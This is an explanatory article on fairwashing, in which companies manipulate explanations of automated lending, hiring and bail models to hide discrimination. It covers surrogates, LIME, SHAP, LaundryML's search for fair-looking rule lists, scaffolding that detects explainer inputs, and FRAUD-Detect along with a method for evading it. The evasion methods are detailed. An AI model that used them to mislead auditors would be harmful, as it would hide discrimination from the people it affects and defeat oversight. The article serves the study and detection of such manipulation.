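# Manipulating Explanations of Automated Decisions to Conceal Discrimination (Fairwashing)

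## How explanations are used to check a decision system for discrimination

Fairwashing means creating a false impression that a decision-making model is fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word for "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". Banks, employers, insurers and courts use models that learn from past records, and if those records contain discrimination, the models can repeat it. Many of these models are black boxes to an auditor, either because they are too complicated to read or because the company that runs them keeps them secret. The auditor may be a regulator, a court's expert, a researcher or a group of rejected applicants. Researchers have built tools that explain a black box's decisions after it has been trained, and auditors use these post hoc explanations to look for bias. The company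 under audit often helps produce the explanation, which gives it a chance to hide bias.

Consider a lender with 1,000 applicants, 500 men and 500 women. Its model approves 300 of the men and 200 of the women, 60% against 40%. The parity gap is the difference between the two approval rates:

parity gap = | P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman) | = | 0.60 − 0.40 | = 0.20

A gap of zero is called demographic parity. Some auditors prefer the ratio of the two rates, here 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. American employment regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact. The invented lender is realistic. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, fitted a simple statistical model to 20,000 applications to a Southern European digital lender. The model left out the sensitive attributes (characteristics such as race or sex on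 which decisions should not depend), but the ratio for a disadvantaged subgroup was still 0.67. A neural network predicted defaults better but had a worse ratio, 0.58.

A parity gap alone does not show whether the lender discriminates. The women who applied might have had lower incomes or heavier debts, and other fairness measures compare the model's error rates across groups instead of its approval rates. Auditors therefore use explanations to try to find out what produced the gap. Lenders can use them too. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, drawn from a 2022 study by the research organisation FinRegLab, covers open-source tools and tools from seven financial technology companies, and examines whether they help lenders meet fair-lending rules, for instance by finding a less discriminatory model.

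### What the auditor can see

An auditor with the least access sees only decisions, such as which loan applicants were approved. Those records are enough to compute a parity gap if they are good, but often they aren't. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage. The auditor's task was to estimate parity between groups, which is one of the simplest available. Common ways of protecting privacy, such as removing or anonymising parts of individual records, could sharply increase the errors in these estimates. They also observe that companies mostly grant access on their own terms, and that a company can hand over poor data and take credit for cooperating.

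Query access is better because the auditor can write applications, submit them and read the model's decisions. The auditor can then change "man" to "woman" on a thousand forms and count how many decisions change. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets query access as the minimum an auditor should have, partly because the decisions show how the system would behave in practice. That reasoning holds only if the auditor and the customers use the same system and it behaves the same way for both.

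In other cases, the lender runs an explanation tool on its own model and sends the auditor the output, such as a chart of the features that mattered most. What the auditor sees of the model then depends on the lender's choices.

Auditors can check a model most thoroughly when they have full access to it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish white-box access, which lets auditors inspect the model's internal numbers, from "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and documentation. They argue that both allow far more scrutiny than queries alone. A company can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its model's internal reasoning remains biased, and a company that knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's output on the test cases.

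Companies rarely offer that much, and they commonly cite trade secrecy as the reason. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes firms routinely using intellectual property protections to block inquiry into their algorithms. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think trade secrecy justifies withholding much less than companies claim. Trade secrecy exists mainly to let innovators recover their investment before competitors copy them. If a public agency pays a developer to build a system to order, the contract has already covered that investment. A company can also disclose decision outcomes and error rates by group without exposing any secret. The lender, for example, could publish its 60% and 40% figures without revealing its formula. Cofone and Strandburg would let strong disparities in such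 figures trigger a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could try to rebut.

Casper and colleagues add that auditors could inspect a model on the company's premises or through a controlled interface, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. A company could therefore allow a proper inspection and still keep its model secret. But where the company sets the terms, an explanation is the obvious compromise because it seems to answer the auditor's question, may satisfy a legal duty to explain, and doesn't require the company to hand over the model.

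### Surrogates, LIME and SHAP

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box. To make one, the company runs the black box on a set of people, records the decisions and fits something readable to them. The result might be a short list of rules: reject anyone with more than two missed payments; otherwise approve anyone earning over 30,000; reject the rest. Aïvodji and colleagues use the term "suing group" for the people whose decisions the company has to explain. If X is that group, b the black box and c the surrogate, then

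fidelity(c) = (number of people x in X for whom c(x) = b(x)) / (number of people in X)

Suppose the lender's surrogate agrees with the model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants, giving it a fidelity of 0.90. The surrogate's rules incorrectly predict the model's decisions for the other 100 applicants, and the fidelity figure doesn't show how many of them are women. A surrogate can also cover a single decision, in which case its fidelity is either 1 or 0.

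LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, builds a small surrogate around one person. Say the lender rejects an applicant and she asks why. LIME makes many altered copies of her application, with more income in one and fewer missed payments in another, and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble her. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the task as choosing the linear model g that minimises

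Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, x′ runs over the altered copies, and π(x′) measures how close each copy is to the real application x. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity, which LIME measures by the number of features g uses, to keep the explanation short. The weights in g are the attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to this one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a good local fit does not guarantee a good global fit. A feature can strongly affect the prediction for one applicant but have very little effect across the other 999.

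SHAP treats explanation as a problem of fair division. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start with the average prediction over a set of reference records, the background data, and ask how to share out the difference between that average and the prediction for one person. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one by one. Before the first, the best guess is the average. After the last, it is the model's actual output. Each feature moves the guess when it appears, and its attribution is the average of those moves over every possible order:

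φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and M is the total number of features. In the usual approximation, v(S) is the average output when the features in S take the applicant's values and the other features take values from the background data. The factorials give the number of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Economists call the φᵢ Shapley values, after the game theorist who devised them in 1953.

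For a linear model, the order makes no difference, and a feature's attribution is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average. Suppose the lender's model computes a probability of approval by adding 0.01 for every thousand of income, subtracting 0.05 for every missed payment, adding 0.20 for men, and adding a constant that brings the average to 0.50. The average applicant earns 40,000 and has missed one payment. For a woman who earns 30,000 and has missed three payments, the attributions are −0.10 for income and −0.10 for missed payments. Half the applicants are men, so her attribution for sex is 0.20 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.10. Her probability of approval is 0.20, and the three attributions add up to the whole drop from 0.50. If men and women have the same average income and payment record, the sex term alone produces approval rates of 60% for men and 40% for women, and an auditor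 can see its effect in the attributions.

The common model-agnostic version of SHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted fit of the same form as LIME's, using weights chosen to recover those values. Both methods therefore run the lender's model on made-up applications. SHAP, for example, may combine one applicant's age of 22 with another's thirty years of employment. Researchers call such combinations off-distribution inputs because real applications rarely look like them.

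Gradient attributions score each input feature by the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature, so a feature scores high if a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. Computing them requires access to the model's internals. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes gradient attributions alongside perturbation methods.

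### Why a low attribution to sex proves little

The lender could instead use a model that never receives the applicant's sex. This model approves everyone with five years of unbroken employment and rejects everyone else. The condition holds for 300 of the 500 men and 200 of the 500 women, so the approval rates are the same as before.

When an auditor applies SHAP honestly to this model, with all 1,000 applicants as background data, the average prediction is 0.50 and an approved applicant's prediction is 1. SHAP attributes the whole difference of 0.50 to employment history and none to sex, which is correct because the model does not use sex. Yet the parity gap is still 0.20, so the zero for sex is not enough reason to end the audit. Unbroken employment is acting as a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a sensitive one. It may also predict repayment well enough to justify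 its use, and the explanation is useful because it points the auditor to that question.

Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs is called fairness through unawareness, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that proxies are its "clear shortcoming". In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) tested a model on Adult, a standard set of 1994 US census records used to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They retrained the model until its output did not depend on sex. The old and new models still agreed on more than 98% of test cases, and the parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attributions to marital status and relationship rose to compensate. These two features can stand in for sex because their possible values include "wife", as Laberge, Aïvodji and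 colleagues (2022) point out in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*.

Begley and colleagues distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse. A model is functionally independent of sex if changing the entry for sex never changes the output. It satisfies demographic parity if its output is statistically independent of sex, meaning that approval rates are the same for men and women. Attributions to sex concern functional independence, and a model can be functionally independent of sex but still approve men and women at very different rates.

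Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, found the same problem with race while testing a debugging tool on the Adult dataset, although nobody in the experiment was trying to hide anything. Race had an average SHAP importance of 0.010, against 0.891 for years of education, but the ratio of favourable predictions between racial groups was 0.564, well below the four-fifths threshold. They suspect that other features acted as proxies for race, but did not trace which ones.

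### Concealment, honest error and the points of control

Explanations can mislead even when the company is honest. When two features are strongly correlated, a model can rely on either one and predict about equally well, and which one it relies on may depend on the random seed used in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of a credit model in which postcode ranks third in importance but could drop to eighth after retraining with another seed. For such pairs, an audit for proxies based on one trained model is about as reliable as a coin flip. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, explain that LIME and SHAP can also fit a model less accurately around minority applicants, because the data there are sparse.

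Fairwashing, as used here, is deliberate. Aïvodji and colleagues imagine a company that fears an audit and prepares a flattering explanation for it. Slack and colleagues imagine one that must let regulators query its model before they will approve it, and that wants its biased model approved anyway. An auditor who has only one reassuring chart usually can't tell whether the company meant it to mislead or it misleads by chance, because of the random seed used in training. Averaging attributions over several retrained models, as *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends, reduces the effect of the seed but does little to stop a company from choosing which chart to send.

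Popoola and Sheppard argue that post hoc methods can never certify that a model applies the same reasoning to two groups. For any unfair model, someone could build a second one that makes the same decisions about real applicants but gives a fair model's answers on every input the explainer tries. The explainer would then produce a fair model's explanation. The argument is sound, but only if the explainer's inputs can be distinguished from real applications. This condition is often met with LIME and SHAP, which fabricate their inputs, but not when an auditor counts approvals among the lender's actual customers.

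How a company can bend an explanation depends on what it controls:

- If it trains the surrogate, it can search many candidates for one that imitates the model well and has a smaller parity gap, which is what Aïvodji and colleagues' program LaundryML does.
- If it selects the explanation method or its settings, it can try several and report the one that looks best.
- If it controls how the model responds to unusual inputs, it can use what Slack and colleagues call scaffolding, a wrapper that makes a biased model act fairly only on inputs that look like an explainer's.
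- If it controls training, it can push down the attribution to a chosen feature while barely changing the decisions. In text models it can do the same to attention, the weights a model places on different words.
- If it supplies the data, it can choose which records the explainer sees, including SHAP's background data, and how to encode the features.
- If it runs the explainer on its own servers, or answers the auditor's queries through a separate system, it can show the auditor something other than what its customers get.

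Ferry and colleagues list published attacks at most of these points and single out remotely supplied explanations as particularly hard to check. Better access removes some opportunities for manipulation. An auditor with query access can train a surrogate without the company's help and choose the explanation method, but the company still supplies the model that answers the queries.

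## Explaining an unfair model with a fairer surrogate

A company that trains its own surrogate can use LaundryML, which Aïvodji and colleagues published in 2019, to search for one that makes its model look fairer. LaundryML needs only the black-box model's decisions, so it works on any type of model. Its explanations are rule lists, like the lender's rules about missed payments and income.

### How LaundryML searches

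The program works in four steps:

1. It labels everyone in the suing group with the black box's decision. Whether the applicants really repaid their loans plays no part.
2. It searches for the rule list with the lowest score, using an existing algorithm called CORELS. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and abandons a partial list as soon as it can prove that no extension would beat the best list so far.
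3. It bans one of the conditions in the winning list and searches again, which forces a different list. It repeats this with other conditions and with the new lists until, in the 2019 experiments, it had 50 candidates.
4. The company picks the candidate it likes best.

The ordinary version of CORELS penalises only errors and length. LaundryML adds a penalty for unfairness:

score = (1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

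Error is 1 minus the list's fidelity, unfairness is the list's own parity gap, and length is its number of rules. The company sets β between 0 and 1 according to how much it cares about looking fair. It sets λ to keep the list short. At λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it improves the rest of the score by more than 0.005.

Suppose the lender has two lists of equal length. List A gets 5% of the model's decisions wrong and has a parity gap of 0.18, close to the model's 0.20. List B gets 12% wrong but has a gap of only 0.04. Leaving length aside, at β = 0.1 list A scores 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.063 and list B scores 0.112, so the program selects list A, which represents the model more faithfully. At β = 0.7 the scores are 0.141 and 0.064, so it selects list B.

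LaundryML produces many candidate rule lists because a single list is rarely the best on both fidelity and fairness. With 50 to choose from, someone at the company can also consider things the formula leaves out, such as which rules sound most reasonable.

### One explanation for the group, or one for each complainant

Aïvodji and colleagues tested the program on the Adult census dataset and on about 6,000 records of Florida defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. Researchers usually call the second dataset COMPAS, after the risk-scoring software used in those cases, and train models on it to predict who will reoffend within two years. The black box in both experiments was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

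In the global version, a single rule list must explain the decisions about the whole suing group. The researchers ran 12 combinations of β and λ on each dataset, discarded every list whose parity gap was more than half the black box's, and kept the most faithful of the rest. On Adult, the black box's gap was 0.13 and the chosen list's was 0.058, with a fidelity of 0.908. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 0.748, meaning the list disagreed with the black box on about a quarter of decisions. An auditor who required 90% fidelity would reject the COMPAS list.

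The researchers also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output, on the black boxes and on the lists chosen as surrogates. On Adult, gender dropped from second in the black box to last in the surrogate. On COMPAS, race dropped from fifth to thirteenth. An auditor who examined the surrogate instead of the model would therefore get reassuring results, even though the tool works properly.

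In the local version, each complainant gets her own rule list. LaundryML finds the people most similar to her, a neighbourhood 10% the size of the suing group, and fits lists to the model's decisions about them. Among the lists that give her the same decision as the model, the company picks the one with the smallest parity gap in that neighbourhood. The Adult experiment covered 2,634 women who received the unfavourable prediction and whose neighbourhoods had a parity gap above 0.05. At β = 0.1, LaundryML found a list that agreed with the model for 92.9% of them. At β = 0.9, it found one for every woman, each with a parity gap of zero. For the 285 Black defendants in the COMPAS experiment, the best lists at least halved the gap.

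The Adult result is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule list that rejects everyone in the neighbourhood has no parity gap and still matches the decision to reject the complainant. It also scores well at β = 0.9, where lower is better. If the model approves 20% of the neighbours, this list scores 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, while a perfect copy of the model, with a parity gap of at least 0.05, scores at least 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Some of the 2,634 explanations may have been little better than this list. A complainant who sees only her own case could not easily tell, since a local explanation has to match only one decision.

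### Why high fidelity leaves room for a fairer surrogate

A surrogate can agree with a model on more than 90% of decisions and have less than half the model's parity gap, because closing the gap takes fewer changed decisions than most people expect.

Say a model approves a share of men that exceeds the share of women by Δ. Turning one approved man into a rejected one lowers the men's rate by 1 divided by the number of men. Turning one rejected woman into an approved one raises the women's rate by 1 divided by the number of women. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, use the same counting to find the fairest model at a given accuracy. Each change does more when the group is smaller, so the cheapest way to close the gap is to make every change in the smaller group. If that group has n members, it takes n × Δ changes. As a share of all decisions:

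smallest possible error = (smaller group's share) × Δ

The lender's applicants are 500 men and 500 women, and the gap in approval rates is 0.20, so a surrogate with no gap must differ from the model on at least 0.5 × 0.20 = 10% of applicants. It could approve 100 of the 300 rejected women, which would give it 90% fidelity. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants were women, with the same approval rates of 60% and 40%, it would need to approve just 20 more women. That is 2% of all decisions, so fidelity could be as high as 98%. A surrogate that only shrinks the gap, from Δ to δ, must differ from the model on at least (smaller group's share) × (Δ − δ) of applicants.

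The same bound follows from a theorem in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019). If a predictor satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. If we treat the black box's decisions as the truth, the surrogate's error rates among men and women must add up to at least Δ. The overall error is a weighted average of the two, and neither weight is below the smaller group's share, which gives the formula above. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can be small even when the error for a minority is large. In the example with 100 women, the surrogate's fidelity is 98% overall, 100% among men and 80% among women. FRAUD-Detect, the detection method in *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022), uses this difference in fidelity between groups.

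The bound assumes that the surrogate can change any individual decision without affecting others, which a short rule list usually can't do. To close the lender's gap with the fewest changes to the model's decisions, the list would have to approve 100 rejected women and match the model for everyone else. This is possible only if a few conditions happen to single out those women. A rule that mentions sex would make this easier, but the company would probably not want to show it to an auditor.

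The smaller group is never more than half of the total, so in the 2019 results, narrowing the gap between groups from 0.13 to 0.058 on Adult required changing at most 3.6% of decisions, and narrowing it from 0.17 to 0.080 on COMPAS required changing at most 4.5%. The rule lists failed to match the original models on 9.2% and 25.2% of decisions, respectively. Most of the COMPAS list's errors must come from the difficulty of copying a random forest with a few rules, or from changing more decisions than necessary to narrow the gap.

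Two studies of models trained on real outcomes, with no black box to imitate, show the difference that simplicity makes. Dai and colleagues put no restriction on the form of the model: any pattern of approvals and rejections counted. They could remove the whole parity gap for less than half a percentage point of accuracy on a German credit dataset and a health dataset, and for slightly more than two points on Adult. (Accuracy is cheaper to give up than fidelity, because changing the prediction for someone whose outcome is close to a coin toss costs almost no accuracy, whereas every changed decision costs the same in fidelity.)

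In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) studied scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points and compare the total with a threshold. They allowed models to lose up to a fifth of the best scoring system's advantage over always predicting the most common outcome. Even with this allowance, every scoring system on Adult with fewer than 20 non-zero coefficients favoured men. On COMPAS, systems with five coefficients had a parity gap of at least 0.187 that disadvantaged African-American defendants. These figures come from training samples of only 500 people, but they suggest that an auditor can make fairwashing harder by demanding a very short explanation.

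### New people and new models

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that their rule lists were slightly less faithful for people outside the suing group. This suggested a way to catch a company by keeping a second group secret and checking whether the explanation is unfaithful for that group. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in a much larger study.

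The researchers used Adult, COMPAS, records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, and records of Taiwanese credit card holders. On each dataset they trained four kinds of black box: a neural network, a random forest and two other methods that combine many small models. The surrogates were logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees. The researchers set a ceiling on unfairness, trained the most faithful surrogate they could under it, and repeated this for 300 ceilings and ten random splits of the data. They measured unfairness with the parity gap and with three measures that compare error rates between groups.

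For every combination of black box and fairness measure, logistic regressions that were at least 50% less unfair than the black box had a fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on the marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on the credit card data. Honest surrogates of the same type were not much more faithful, so requiring fairness reduced fidelity only slightly. An auditor therefore can't treat a modest fidelity such as 81% as a sign of manipulation, because an honest logistic regression may have about the same fidelity. The credit card result is the least informative of the four, because those black boxes had parity gaps of only 0.02 to 0.03, and halving so small a gap requires changing less than 1% of decisions.

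Most of the surrogates also had about the same balance between fidelity and unfairness on people the company had not seen as on the suing group. Fidelity dropped considerably in only a fraction of cases, so testing explanations on a secret second group would catch some manipulated ones but miss the majority. A company could bring the results for the two groups even closer with training methods designed to keep a model fair on new data. This similarity between groups also lets the company reuse an explanation it prepared for one set of complainants with the next.

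Companies update their models often, and an old explanation might not fit the new model. To test this, the researchers fitted a surrogate to one black box and measured its fidelity to the other three. In one example on Adult, a logistic regression with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 94%, 95% and 93% fidelity to the other models. The surrogate's false positive rates could differ between groups by at most 0.05. The black boxes had a gap of about 0.06, so the surrogate only had to be slightly fairer than they were. The researchers also tried stricter and looser limits, and found high fidelity after transfer in many combinations of models.

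Some transfer is to be expected. Replacing the black box doesn't change the surrogate's decisions, so its parity gap on the same people stays the same. Its fidelity can fall, but by no more than the share of people on whom the two black boxes disagree. If the new model agrees with the old one on 96% of people, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to the old model has at least 91% fidelity to the new one.

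### The Rashomon set

There are usually many models that perform a task about equally well, and researchers call them the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In the definition that Aïvodji and colleagues use, it contains every model f of a chosen type, such as all logistic regressions, for which

L(f) ≤ (1 + τ) × L(f*)

Here f* is a reference model, usually the best one available, L measures the loss, and τ is the tolerance. For a surrogate, the loss is its disagreement with the black box. Fairwashing succeeds only when the set is diverse enough to contain a fair-looking surrogate, one with a clearly smaller parity gap than the black box. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations (2026)* gives the same reason why a company can optimise a surrogate for both fairness and fidelity.

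On the credit card data, Langlade and colleagues examined scoring systems that kept at least 99% of the best system's advantage over always guessing the most common outcome. Some predicted default more often for women, by up to 16 percentage points, and others more often for men, by up to about 6. With decision diagrams, which are like decision trees whose branches can rejoin, the gap ranged from 28 points in one direction to 19 in the other. These ranges are averages over small training samples, and they varied considerably between samples.

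Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, found similar variety among surrogates of a black box. They studied model theft, in which someone queries a company's model to train a copy. They made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small part of the network. On a task that predicts income from census data, the variants with few units switched off were still faithful to the company's model, but some variant disagreed with the main copy on 8% to 10% of people. Measures of fairness between Black and white people also differed across variants, more on the income and employment tasks than on a third task about moving house. The study did not search for fair copies, so the full range of fairness is probably wider.

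Even when the range is wide, a company may not come across the fairest surrogate by accident. Dai and colleagues drew models at random from Rashomon sets and found them far less fair than the fairest model at the same accuracy. A surrogate much fairer than its black box is therefore some evidence of a deliberate search, but weak by itself. On the German credit data, with a tolerance of two points of accuracy, picking from the fairest 2.5% of random draws would have cut the gap by 46%. A company could do that by retraining with many random seeds and keeping the model it preferred.

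The Rashomon set also helps explain why Adult was easier to fairwash than COMPAS. Aïvodji and colleagues computed the range of parity gaps among logistic regressions at fidelities between 70% and 98%. The range was wider on Adult, while the faithful surrogates on COMPAS stayed closer to the black box's own gap. The COMPAS models also had larger parity gaps, 0.24 to 0.28 against 0.16 or 0.17 on Adult, so a surrogate had to change more decisions to halve the gap, even if it made no other mistakes. The researchers propose using the range of gaps among faithful surrogates to measure how exposed a model is to fairwashing. An auditor could compute it with query access and a suitable set of people.

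### Keeping the decisions and changing the reasons

A surrogate with perfect fidelity makes the same decisions as the model, so it has the same parity gap on the same people. It can still mislead about which features the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with a model that depends only on a prohibited feature and an explanation that depends only on a permitted one. If the two features always have the same value, the explanation matches the model's decision every time. In the lender's case, suppose all applicants of one race lived in a single postcode and no other applicants did. If the model rejected them for their race, the explanation "reject this postcode" would match its decision on every application.

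Real features are less tidy, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. The error of the best explanation without prohibited features is at most

(error of the best explanation of any kind) + 2 × (restriction error) + (loss from leaving the features out of the explanation)

The restriction error is how often the black box disagrees with the best model that avoids the prohibited features. It is small when the prohibited features can be inferred from the others. The last term is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that model must avoid the prohibited features too. With values of 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the company can find an innocent-looking explanation with at least 96.5% fidelity.

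A study with 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, tested whether such explanations fool people. The data described about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and the task was to predict who would flee or commit another crime. The students first marked which of 37 features a model should and shouldn't use. They objected most to race and gender, and the features they most wanted included were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

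Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, which the students disliked, and ignored the two features they wanted. The model was a readable set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some students directly. They also produced three explanations of it in the same format, using a program that chose rules for high fidelity, with instructions about which features to include or leave out. Each of 41 students saw one of the four rule sets, chosen at random, and answered whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it".

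| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations were about equally faithful, so fidelity can't account for the difference between 10% and 88%. The students' written reasons also suggest that they trusted the model when the explanations left out race and gender, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. A company that had all three explanations could send only the last one, much as it can choose between LIME and SHAP.

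About ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students were not professional auditors, and they judged the model from a page of rules without testing it. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six participants an interactive tool that could answer questions such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

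## Whether a fairwashed surrogate can be detected

Neither overall fidelity nor how it changes on new people or models reliably reveals a fairwashed surrogate. But in 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues suspected that fidelity might still be low for particular subgroups. They also suspected that someone with enough pairs of honest and manipulated explanations could train a classifier to tell them apart. Shamsabadi and colleagues pursued the subgroup idea a year later with a detector called FRAUD-Detect.

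FRAUD-Detect compares the surrogate's decisions with the black box's, group by group. The auditor needs the suing group's records, the decisions its members received, and a way to run the surrogate on those records, but doesn't need to query the black box. The group's members already have their decisions when the audit begins, so the company can't adjust those decisions to suit the auditor.

### Honest surrogates also understate the gap

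Treat the black box's decisions as the truth. Let T be the surrogate's true-positive rate, the share of people approved by the black box whom the surrogate also approves. Let F be its false-positive rate, the share of people rejected by the black box whom the surrogate approves. If the black box approves a share p of some group, the surrogate approves

p × T + (1 − p) × F = F + p × (T − F)

Now suppose T and F are the same for men and women. Subtracting the women's approval rate from the men's removes the first F and leaves

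surrogate's gap = (T − F) × black box's gap

If a surrogate has the same error rates in both groups, its parity gap equals the model's gap multiplied by T − F, where T is the share of the model's positive decisions that the surrogate also labels positive, and F is the share of the model's negative decisions that it labels positive. T − F equals 1 only when the surrogate copies every decision, so any other surrogate with equal error rates has a smaller parity gap than the model it explains, even if nobody has manipulated it.

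The lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 0.20. An honest surrogate approves, in both groups, 90% of the people the model approves (T = 0.9) and 10% of those it rejects (F = 0.1). It therefore approves 270 + 20 = 290 men and 180 + 30 = 210 women, or 58% and 42%, a gap of 0.16. Its decisions differ from the model's for 100 of the 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 90%.

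A fairwashed surrogate could reject 50 of the men the model approved and approve 50 of the women it rejected. It then approves 250 people in each group and has no gap at all. It also disagrees with the model about 100 people, so its fidelity is 90% too. The fidelity is even the same for men as for women, because there are 50 errors in each group. The manipulation becomes visible only when the auditor separates wrongful approvals from wrongful rejections:

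| | T, men | T, women | F, men | F, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest surrogate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fairwashed surrogate | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.17 |

All the fairwashed surrogate's errors about men are rejections, and all its errors about women are approvals.

### How FRAUD-Detect scores the difference

For each group, FRAUD-Detect lists four rates: T, F, 1 − T and 1 − F. It then compares the two lists using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

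KL = Σ aᵢ × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here the aᵢ are one group's rates and the bᵢ are the other's. For the honest surrogate, the two groups' rates are identical, so it scores zero. The auditor treats a surrogate as fairwashed if it scores above a chosen threshold.

The formula can't be calculated for the lender's fairwashed surrogate, which rejects none of the women the model approved, so one term divides by zero. Shamsabadi and colleagues had the same problem in some runs, where the divergence became infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count. Adding 1 gives the surrogate a score of 0.61, while adding 0.1 gives 1.00. An auditor therefore has to settle the smoothing rule before choosing a threshold.

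An auditor with these records can find the lender's parity gap without FRAUD-Detect, and can compare the model's approval rates with the surrogate's to see how much of the gap the explanation leaves out. FRAUD-Detect is meant to help determine whether the omission was deliberate. Shamsabadi and colleagues point out that a difference between the model's gap and the surrogate's can't settle that question, because ordinary design choices also produce such differences.

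### The tests, and a company that knows the detector

The researchers tested FRAUD-Detect on Adult, COMPAS and the Portuguese bank's marketing data. They used four kinds of black box, with logistic regressions and decision trees as surrogates. They trained the surrogates under increasingly strict limits on the parity gap and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. The divergence generally rose as the surrogate's parity gap shrank. For decision trees explaining a random forest on COMPAS, halving the gap quadrupled the divergence.

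The published averages are less clear-cut. Shamsabadi and colleagues report them at two strengths of manipulation, which they label 5% and 50% fairwashing. These are the figures for logistic regressions explaining AdaBoost, a method that combines many small models:

| Dataset | KL divergence at 5% | KL divergence at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.101 ± 0.029 | 0.164 ± 0.075 |
| Adult | 0.132 ± 0.069 | 0.170 ± 0.117 |
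| Bank marketing | 0.033 ± 0.018 | 0.036 ± 0.022 |

The ranges overlap on all three datasets, and on the marketing data they are almost identical. They are further apart for some other combinations, such as logistic regressions explaining a neural network on Adult, where the divergence rose from 0.128 ± 0.017 to 0.213 ± 0.048. But no single threshold suits every dataset, because a barely manipulated surrogate scores roughly 0.1 on COMPAS, while every average on the marketing data is below 0.06, even at 50% fairwashing.

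A company that knows about FRAUD-Detect can search for the surrogate with the smallest parity gap while limiting the loss of fidelity and keeping the KL divergence within the detection threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues used this method to find logistic regression surrogates, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2. On COMPAS, one AdaBoost model had a parity gap of 0.214. At a threshold of 0.2, the company could escape detection with a surrogate that had no gap, and at 0.1 it could still reduce the gap to 0.107.

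The researchers call the detector robust because a company that evades it "only achieves parity gaps greater than 10%". That seems too generous. In the COMPAS example, the company hides half the gap at a threshold of 0.1 and all of it at 0.2. Surrogates at 5% fairwashing also score about 0.1 on average, so an auditor using that threshold would often flag companies that had hidden almost nothing. Stricter thresholds leave less room for manipulation but would flag more of these companies. On Adult, the search program did not reliably find the fairest surrogate, so a real company might achieve a smaller gap than the published results suggest.

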